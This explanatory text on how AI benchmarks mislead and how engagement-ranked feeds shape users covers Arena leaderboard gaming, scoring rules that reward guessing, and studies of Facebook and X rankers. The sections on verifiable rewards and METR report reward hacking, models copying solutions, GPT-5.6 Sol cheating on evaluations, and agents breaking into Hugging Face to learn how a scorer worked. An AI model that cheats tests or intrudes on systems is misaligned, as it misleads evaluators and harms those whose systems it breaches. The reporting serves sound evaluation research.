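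Publishing the best of many scores inflates a ranking even if the variants are equally good, because the top score, like the best of 100 responses, tends to include a lucky error. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the site. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them.

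The difference could easily be due to chance, and a company that can hide the lower score can report only the one that chance raised. If the reported margins of error are the usual 95% margins, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 21 points too high on average.

A company that tests 27 variants would normally make them differ from one another. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real preference among voters for one version. If so, choosing that version makes the model better at winning votes, though not necessarily at anything else.

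Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of private testing, but they report inconsistent results. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20 variants. The submissions to the actual site are better evidence.

The researchers also could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they do not know how many points Meta gained from its 27 attempts. They add that a ranked model was not guaranteed to be the version the public could use, and cite press coverage of Llama 4 Maverick. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor whose models also appeared on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of their models to voters less often than rival models.

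### Learning what voters like

Companies can also train for the leaderboard. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on private evaluations, warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects that Arena voters favour. Those voters are an unusual group that skews towards software developers. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

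Voters also repeat prompts. Of those submitted in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so a company with plenty of recent Arena data can predict some of what voters will ask next. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with publicly available parameters had together received less than a third.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports an experiment in which three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model were trained in the same way, except that 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples came from Chatbot Arena. On 500 difficult Arena prompts, the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of contests respectively against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Arena data did not improve their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, which were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

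Singh and colleagues read this as over-adaptation to the leaderboard. The results show that the gain was narrow, but not that it was worthless. MMLU tests factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and a model could become much better at answering open-ended requests without learning any new facts. In addition, the judge in these contests was GPT-4o, not a person. Landgrebe and Smith cite research showing that AI judges favour longer answers and can be swayed by citations and formatting, so some of the gain may reflect style. A test with human judges and answers of equal length would help settle this.

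Developers can also train a reward model directly on Arena votes. A later section covers the habits that models learn from this kind of approval.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A benchmark's scoring rule can reward models for guessing instead of admitting ignorance, even if the benchmark is well made and none of its questions have leaked. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever the model has any chance of being right.

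Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that benchmark grading helps to explain why chatbots *hallucinate*, or state falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used strict right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but even under its scoring guide, an honest "I don't know" might score lower than a reasonable answer that contained a falsehood.

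The remedy they propose is to take points away for mistakes. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points and the model has a chance $p$ of being right, the average score for answering is

$$p - c(1-p)$$

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the guess with a 20% chance of being right scores $0.2 - 3 \times 0.8 = -2.2$ on average, so the model scores higher by abstaining. With a penalty of $c$ points, answering raises the expected score only if the chance $p$ of being right is greater than $c/(1+c)$, which is 75% when the penalty is 3.

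Changing a benchmark's scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One model abstains on the 40 questions it doesn't know and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 8 more right and 32 wrong on average, and scores 68. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the model that abstains still scores 60, but the one that guesses scores −28.

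Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer. Otherwise, developers have to guess how cautious the model should be, and no single level of caution suits every test. They also want this change made in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test does little good if every prominent leaderboard still rewards guessing.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in current chatbots is due to benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues don't compare models built with right-or-wrong benchmarks in mind to models built without them. They also prove that errors tend to arise earlier, during the initial training on text, even if every sentence in that text is true. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Grading helps explain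 why later training doesn't remove these errors.

Two experiments have tested whether changing the rewards changes the behaviour. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B, the open model from the legal-reasoning experiment, the same reward for admitting uncertainty as for a correct answer, and no reward for an error. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the trained model abstained 27.5% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 49.4% to 60.9%.

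The share of all GPQA questions the model got wrong fell from about half to 28%, while the share it got right fell to 44%. The new model is probably better for anyone who will act on its answers, yet it would rank below the old one on a leaderboard that scores answers only as right or wrong. It is also a little surprising that the model didn't learn to always answer "I don't know", since that would have earned the full reward. A developer who used this reward more aggressively would need to watch for that.

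*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment with an adjustable reward for abstaining. Moderate rewards considerably reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. These experiments support the claim that rewards influence guessing, but they applied rewards directly in training. A public benchmark usually affects models less directly, through the choices developers make to score well on it.

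### Passing the test without doing the task

The experiment with adjustable rewards used *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the model for those that pass. Developers can train coding models the same way, using automatic tests as the check. This avoids the cost and biases of human raters, but passing the tests is still a proxy for working software.

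Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts any list of numbers, and the function is tested on three lists. A program that recognises those three lists and returns stored answers will pass. A program that rewrites the tests will also pass, if nothing prevents it. The reward depends only on passing, so training can reinforce such tricks, which are a form of reward hacking.

Models also use shortcuts in evaluations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from a project's record of past changes. Training on automatic tests is a plausible cause, since it can reward such shortcuts. But a finished model's behaviour doesn't show how the model acquired it. To establish the cause, a developer would have to train otherwise identical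 models with different tests.

This makes measurement difficult, as became clear in June 2026 when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a *50% time horizon*, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the time a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. If the horizon is two hours, the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, however long the model itself runs.

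R&D World reported that METR caught Sol cheating at a higher rate than any public model it had evaluated. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating. Under its usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, while excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

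Each method is open to reasonable objections. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure may underrate the model. Counting cheats as successes gives the model credit for work it has not done. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks, which were already scarce. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection would take a person 16 hours or more.

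METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. The usual figure would make Sol about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable than Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR instead judged Sol's capabilities by its results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

AI agents' interest in scoring can extend beyond their assigned tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that AI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

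### Outside the laboratory

A distorted score is most likely to mislead people who cannot run their own tests. A company buying a customer-service chatbot would reasonably prefer a model that scores 68 to one that scores 60. If these are the two models in the guessing example, the company has chosen the one that gives 32 wrong answers in every 100. The leaderboard measured correct answers accurately, but the company mistook that for a measure of reliability, and few leaderboards would have carried a warning against doing so.

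Confident errors reach users. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. When they asked three popular chatbots for the title and year of his doctoral dissertation, none got either right. These examples don't show how common such errors are or that benchmark grading caused them. But right-or-wrong grading rewards this kind of answer, since a date chosen at random is occasionally correct.

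Public debate relies on the same scores. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro to "ground AI safety discussions", according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Anyone who used that dashboard to judge how quickly coding ability was improving was relying partly on tasks that OpenAI later found to be broken. OpenAI also uses evaluation results to help decide which models are safe to release, and it acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for safety. An official who relied on such a score could overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities, because some faulty tests exaggerate them and others hide them. No study cited here counts the purchases or policy decisions that have gone wrong because of flawed scores, so the size of the harm is unknown.

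Firms can make a similar mistake if they judge programmers by how much code they write. Suppose an AI tool doubles the amount of code a team produces, but the number of releases rises by only 20%. Each release now takes about two-thirds more code, and a manager who counted only the code would greatly overestimate the tool's benefit.

The two counts alone are not enough to explain why they differ. Perhaps the tool produces a lot of code that passes its tests but is of little use. Or people may still have to review the code, agree on a design and decide when a product is ready, which would limit the number of releases however good the code is. In both cases the amount of code would be a poor proxy for finished software, but only the first would suggest that the tool had learnt to satisfy tests.

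### When many scores rise together

The usual argument that AI has really improved is that scores on many benchmarks rise together. Leaked answers to a programming test won't help a model with chemistry, and a style that pleases Arena voters won't help it with multiple-choice questions. If a model improves on dozens of tests with different authors, subjects and scoring rules, the simplest explanation is that it has become more capable. METR relied on similar reasoning when its own measurement of Sol failed.

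The experiment with Arena data supports the reply, because narrow training more than doubled performance on Arena prompts while the MMLU score slightly declined. A buyer who looked at both results would have had good reason to be suspicious. Benchmarks can also track real progress for a time before they stop being useful. OpenAI says SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress after its release, and some of its later faults made models look worse than they were.

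But agreement between benchmarks is reassuring only if their faults are independent, and nearly all of them share some faults. A model that learns to guess will score higher on all nine benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' sample that mark answers as simply right or wrong. Models also train on text from across the web, which may include the answers to many public tests. A shared fault could raise every model's score by 10 points and leave the rankings unchanged. Agreement is therefore better evidence of which model is more capable than of how reliable either would be at work.

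To find out how well a system works, a buyer needs tasks that no developer has seen and experts to judge the results. OpenAI is moving in this direction with GDPval, for which specialists write tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the answers. This kind of testing is slow and expensive, which is a large part of why automatic benchmarks became popular.

Landgrebe and Smith draw a much stronger conclusion from the faults of benchmarks. They hold that artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the general abilities of a human, is mathematically impossible, and they use the audits to dismiss rising scores as evidence against their view. The audits do weaken that evidence, but a faulty test can't show that the ability it was meant to measure is absent. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say in a footnote that language models are very effective in software engineering when people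 carefully review the output.

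## Ranking feeds by engagement

Social media recommender systems put the posts people are most likely to react to at the top of their feeds. Researchers can measure how this changes what people see by comparing a ranked feed with an unranked one. To find out whether it changes what people think, they have to run experiments on the readers themselves, and the results of those experiments differ.

### How a ranker orders posts

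When someone opens a social media app, the ranking software, or ranker, gathers posts from the accounts the person follows and often from other accounts. It predicts the chance of each reaction to each post, multiplies each chance by a weight the company has chosen for that reaction, and adds up the results for each post. The posts with the highest totals appear first.

If $p_k$ is the predicted chance of reaction $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight, the score of a post is

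$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. If only likes count, A ranks first, with a score of 0.10 to B's 0.04. If a reply is worth 15 likes, A scores $0.10 + 15 \times 0.01 = 0.25$ and B scores $0.04 + 15 \times 0.05 = 0.79$, so B ranks first. B ranks first whenever a reply is worth more than 1.5 likes. Changing the weights can therefore reverse the order even when the posts, the reader and the predictions stay the same.

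Real rankers use more reactions than this. In April 2023 Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). A reply counts the same whether the reader is thanking the author or insulting them, unless the company adds a way to tell the difference.

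### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented change of weights is one Facebook made in early 2018. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed in 2021. The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

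In public, the company gave a different reason. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* that ranking would become "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and said he expected time on the site to fall. Both reasons may have been sincere. In an internal training video, an employee argued that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

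Facebook called its new measure *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN Business report by Metz, describes an internal note of December 2017 on how staff chose the weights in little more than a month. A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction, or a reshare without added text, was worth 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30, and a comment could qualify with as few as about five different words. The company could then multiply the total according to how close the people were, for example by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

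A family photo that gets 40 likes and 2 significant comments earns $40 + 60 = 100$ points. A political post with 5 likes, 10 angry-face reactions and 20 significant comments earns $5 + 50 + 600 = 655$. Even if all the interactions with the political post were discounted because they came from strangers, and those with the photo counted in full, the political post would still score higher, by about 197 to 100.

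To choose the weights, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also used experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. The weights therefore reflected both what people valued and what kept them posting, and the two could conflict. Many of those surveyed did not much value having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with no added text earned five times as many points as a like.

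According to Metz, an internal Facebook note from November 2019 called the change "beneficial for most metrics", including daily users and revenue. Metz says people spent more time looking at their News Feeds, while Hagey and Horwitz say time on the platform fell. The figures may cover different things or different periods. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful, but in repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many felt that the quality of their feeds had dropped.

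Publishers and politicians then complained. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive posts were now the ones spreading. A post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care struggled. In November a Facebook researcher found that links with more negative comments got more clicks, both at BuzzFeed and across 13 other popular publishers and sites.

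An internal report of April 2019 described similar complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Polish parties described a "social civil war" online, according to a Washington Post report in Stars and Stripes (2021). Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

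The publishers and parties that complained had an interest in blaming the software. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that campaigns nastily can use the software as an excuse. But a social media team knows roughly what it has been posting. Facebook's researchers also heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and the complaints fit the company's own data on clicks. Together they are fairly good evidence that the new weights changed what publishers and parties chose to post. They don't show that readers changed their minds, which nobody in these accounts measured.

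Facebook staff proposed changes to the ranker, which boosted posts that it predicted long chains of people would reshare or comment on. After early tests showed that reducing this boost slowed the spread of false content, Facebook reduced it for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to go further. According to her memo, he was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI to measure how well it was serving its users, but was now using it to decide whether to make changes that would serve them better.

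Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction in stages. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that when Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it counted each as five likes because it believed they showed that a post had made a greater emotional impression. It later cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 it told staff that the value would soon be zero. A planning document shows that the team chose between 0 and 0.5 partly by asking the communications department which was easier to defend in public.

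Facebook disputed the conclusions drawn from the leaks. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which had been growing for decades. That is reasonable, but Facebook's staff had made a much narrower claim. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, conceded that people will exploit any optimisation and said the company had a team to deal with them. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was no "sea change", since the ranker had already taken likes, comments and shares into account, and that Facebook had tested it three times, at various strengths, before launch. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of deliberately mischaracterising the company's aims. Leaked memos are also an uneven record, since employees post drafts and opinions alongside settled findings.

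### Why clicks can differ from wishes

A Facebook researcher wrote in December 2019 that engagement with a post "doesn't necessarily mean that a user actually wants to see more of something", according to CBS News. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this idea mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

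In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a person has two decision-makers. *System 1* is impulsive, and if a post appeals to it, the person goes straight on to the next one. *System 2* thinks ahead and takes over only when the post doesn't appeal to system 1. It also decides whether to open the app. In the model, system 2's preferences count as what the person really wants.

Four numbers describe the situation. Each post is worth $\bar v$ on average to system 2 as long as it is still interested, and the time spent on a post would have been worth $W$ elsewhere. After each post there is a chance $q$ that system 2 still wants more. There is also a chance $p$ that a post hooks system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its *moreishness*. A visit then has two phases. In the first, system 2 is enjoying itself. In the second it has had enough but cannot leave until a post fails to hook system 1. Adding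 up the two phases gives the expected benefit and length of a visit:

$$\text{benefit} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the benefit would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app. Suppose $\bar v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$, so system 2 wants 10 posts on average. The table shows what happens as the posts become more moreish.

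| Chance that a post hooks system 1 | Average posts viewed | Benefit to the person |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 11 | 9 |
| 80% | 14 | 6 |
| 90% | 19 | 1 |
| 95% | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

A company that tracked only the middle column would see steady success until its users abruptly quit. It would also have trouble telling this from real improvement. If the posts never hooked system 1 but were interesting enough to raise $q$ to 0.95, the average visit would last 20 posts and the benefit would be 20. A moreishness of about 91% also produces an average visit of 20 posts, but with zero benefit.

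Moreishness can increase the benefit in this model. Suppose the more compelling posts are also more enjoyable, with $\bar v$ rising from 2 at no moreishness towards 2.4 at the maximum. The benefit then rises from 10 to a peak of 11 at 50% moreishness, and falls to zero at about 93%, where visits are longest. Gao and colleagues found much the same rise and fall when they optimised language models against a reward model.

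The platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, and it still fails because it assumes that their behaviour shows what they prefer. Replacing a greedy company with a kind one would therefore not be enough. The model doesn't show how often this happens, and some of its assumptions are debatable. Even on reflection, people may misjudge what they enjoy, and they may like gossip more than they admit. The model also assumes that users accurately predict how a visit will go. Someone who always expects to stay for five minutes may never quit, so the company gets no warning. The model also treats tastes as fixed, so it leaves out anything a platform might gain by changing them.

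### What ranking changes in the feed

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's engagement ranker shows people what they say they want. They recruited 806 American Twitter users over about two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranker would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

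Participants rated the tweets the ranker chose as more partisan than those in the chronological feed, by 0.24 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side, also by 0.24. The largest difference was in how angry the writers seemed, which was 0.47 standard deviations higher overall and 0.75 higher among political tweets. The pattern was similar when GPT-4 judged the tweets instead.

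Overall, participants valued the ranker's tweets slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they valued its political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranker on. For political tweets, what held people's attention therefore differed from what they said they wanted, as can happen in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

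A chronological feed takes people's choices of whom to follow as given, so any difference between it and the engagement feed comes from the ranker. Those choices can matter a great deal. Studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube videos through subscriptions or links from other sites, although many critics had believed that the recommender led them there step by step. Survey answers have a weakness too, because people may be more high-minded when rating twenty tweets for a researcher than when scrolling on their own. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt the feed from people's stated preferences, it became less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranker's feed, but the fall in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other political side.

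*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that participants would see in the ranked and chronological feeds on X, formerly Twitter. Posts averaged 13,212 likes in the ranked feed and 2,781 in the chronological one. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the ranked feed, while those from political activists were 27% more common. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3% more likely.

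Rankers have different effects in different settings. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved users of Facebook and Instagram to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. The users then saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, although they saw less uncivil content on Facebook. The rankers had therefore been limiting political content at the time. Facebook had already weakened its boost for reshared civic posts, so its ranker in this experiment differed somewhat from the 2018 version.

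### What ranking changes in people

Participants in Milli and colleagues' study said they felt worse about the other political side, by 0.17 standard deviations, after reading tweets that the engagement ranker had chosen. They were reacting to each tweet just after reading it. To find out whether opinions change, researchers have to alter people's feeds for longer and ask about their general views.

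Guess and colleagues did this on a large scale, in cooperation with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They randomly assigned consenting users to a chronological feed or the usual ranked one, and measured attitudes at intervals from two weeks to three months after the start. Users with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platforms. Yet the researchers found no detectable effect on political attitudes or on *affective polarisation*, which means hostility towards people who support the opposing party. Other experiments in the same project reduced the amount of reshared content, or of content from like-minded sources. They found no change in attitudes either, as Andrew Guess discusses in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

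A more targeted experiment did find an effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds as they loaded (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model scored each political post for eight warning signs, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile, and these made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

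The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. In one experiment, with 727 people, it then moved hostile posts far down the feed for half of them, which cut the number they saw by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. The day after the study ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

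People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). Both intervals only just exclude zero. But Piccardi and colleagues had registered their plan in advance, and two separate experiments shifted feelings in opposite directions as predicted, which makes a fluke less likely. Most participants didn't notice any change in their feeds, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

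The researchers note that Americans' feelings towards the other party cooled by about as much over three years. This comparison conveys the size of the effect, but it doesn't mean that a week with the extension undid three years of polarisation. Nobody measured whether the warmth lasted. Participants felt about 5 points out of 100 less angry while scrolling through the calmer feed, but the effect on emotions was no longer significant after the experiment. Oddly, a 23% increase in hostile posts had as large an effect as a 91% cut. Perhaps the added posts were stronger, or perhaps the estimates are too imprecise to compare.

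Piccardi and colleagues suggest that platforms could demote hostile posts without losing much engagement, because they found no significant differences in sharing, liking or time spent. But people who saw extra hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group. This difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real difference of that size, which would matter a great deal to a company.

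Unlike these two studies, an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues in the summer of 2023 switched ranking on for people who had been using a feed without it. They paid X users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, and 4,965 completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so some people switched it on, some switched it off, and the rest stayed on the feed they had. The table gives the effect of each switch, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. Effects are in standard deviations, and for political attitudes a positive number means a shift in a conservative or pro-Kremlin direction.

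| Outcome | Switching the ranker on | Switching it off |
|---|---:|---:|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of switching the ranker on are statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Of those who switched it on, 25.2% called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shift seems to have been concentrated among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

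The study also suggests how such an effect could last. People who switched the ranker on were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially political activists. Someone who follows an activist still sees the activist's posts after switching back to a chronological feed.

The result is somewhat uncertain because it rests on the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, most of them by deliberate choice. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but people who avoid a ranked feed may also respond to it differently in ways that no survey records. The study also does not show that optimising for engagement caused the feed to favour conservative posts. The company's owner, Elon Musk, may have had other aims, although an earlier study found that Twitter's ranked feed already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it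 in 2016, long before he bought the company.

### Why the results differ

Whether an experiment introduces or removes the ranker explains much of the difference in results. Guess and colleagues removed the ranker for people who already had it and found no change in attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues also found no change when they removed it, but did find one when they introduced it. If a ranker affects attitudes mainly early on, by shaping whom people follow, an experiment that removes it later will miss the effect. The two studies are therefore compatible, but this doesn't prove that Facebook's ranker had an early effect too, because nobody has run an experiment there that introduces it.

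The experiments also differed in what they changed. Replacing a whole ranker with a chronological feed alters many features at once, and their effects may cancel out. On Facebook, it reduced incivility and time on the site but increased political and untrustworthy content. Piccardi and colleagues altered only the hostile posts, which gives a clearer test of whether hostility matters. It is weaker evidence about rankers, because it doesn't show how many hostile posts an engagement ranker adds. In their data, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

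A study's platform and date also matter. X in 2023 was full of political talk and had a new owner, whereas Facebook in 2020 was already adjusting its ranker for civic posts. A company can also change its ranker during an experiment without telling the researchers.

Longer exposure did not always produce a larger effect. The three-month study found no effect, while the study that changed feeds for a week found one. This would make sense if the warmth towards the other party that Piccardi and colleagues measured soon fades. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in feelings about the other party over seven weeks, but views on current events did change, perhaps because people hold them less firmly than party loyalties.

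None of the experiments on attitudes can measure the effect of engagement ranking on what people post. They assign individuals to different feeds, but everyone still reads posts from the same pool, written by people who have adapted to the ranker. Suppose engagement ranking leads political parties to make 80% of their posts negative, instead of 50%. A person with a ranked feed might see 85% negative posts, and a person with a chronological feed 80%. An experiment comparing them would find a difference of 5 percentage points, but the difference between the ranked feed and a feed in a world where nobody ranked by engagement would be 35. The experiment would miss the other 30 points because they affect both groups equally.

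To detect effects of this kind, researchers would have to compare whole countries or communities, or the same platform before and after a change. The available comparisons are suggestive at best. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of posts by local American party branches. In the first half of 2019, Republican branches got about twice as many shares in total as Democratic ones, even though the Democrats posted more. The researchers called it "possible" that Facebook's ranking changes were responsible. In Spain, insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics and social issues rose by 43% over 15 months, according to a digital security firm cited by Hagey and Horwitz. But that period began before the new weights existed, during the clashes over Catalan independence in the autumn of 2017, which could account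 for much of the rise.

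## When changing the user raises the score

A recommender system can raise engagement by learning what a user likes or by changing it. If a man watches cycling videos, a system that predicts his tastes well will find him better ones. But if people absorbed in a feud between two cyclists click more reliably than people with broad interests, the system can also get more clicks by showing him the feud until he is absorbed in it.

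Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe the same choice for a system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can either improve its predictions or make its users easier to predict. It can also change who its users are, for instance if inflammatory stories attract people with extreme views and drive moderate readers away.

### A two-option example

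To model this, treat the user as a state $z_t$, which covers the user's tastes, beliefs and habits on day $t$. The recommender takes an action $a_t$, which is what it shows that day. The state and the action determine the expected engagement, $r(z_t, a_t)$, and also influence the next day's state, $z_{t+1}$. A system that plans over $H$ days looks for the policy with the largest expected total:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(z_t, a_t)$$

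If $H$ is 1, tomorrow's state never enters the sum, so the system gains nothing from changing it. With a longer horizon, it may.

Suppose mixed content earns 0.5 units of engagement a day indefinitely. Narrow content, all on one theme, earns 0.4 a day for 10 days while the user's tastes shift towards it, and 0.8 a day after that. Over the first 10 days, mixed content earns 5 units and narrow content earns 4. Narrow content's total moves ahead on day 14, and over 100 days it earns $4 + 90 \times 0.8 = 76$ units, compared with 50 for mixed content.

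Many systems have no fixed cut-off and instead give each day's engagement a fraction $\gamma$ of the previous day's weight. Over an unlimited future, narrow content then scores higher than mixed content if $0.4 + 0.4\gamma^{10} > 0.5$, which means $\gamma$ above about 0.87. An engineer who raised $\gamma$ from 0.8 to 0.9 would switch the best policy from mixed to narrow content, and so create an incentive to narrow users' tastes, even if they only wanted to give more weight to keeping users.

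We can't tell from the example whether the change is bad, because someone who learns to enjoy opera may also be slightly bored for ten evenings and delighted afterwards.

### Long and short horizons

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result for a simple class of models in which a person can change in only one way and cannot change back. If the system can get a higher long-run average reward from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, every optimal policy causes the change when the horizon is long enough. In the example, the averages are 0.8 for the changed person and 0.5 for the unchanged one.

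A short horizon removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait raises engagement today but erodes users' trust later, so a system optimised only for today's clicks will promote it, while one with a longer horizon may avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Adjusting the horizon alone therefore can't remove every incentive to influence users.

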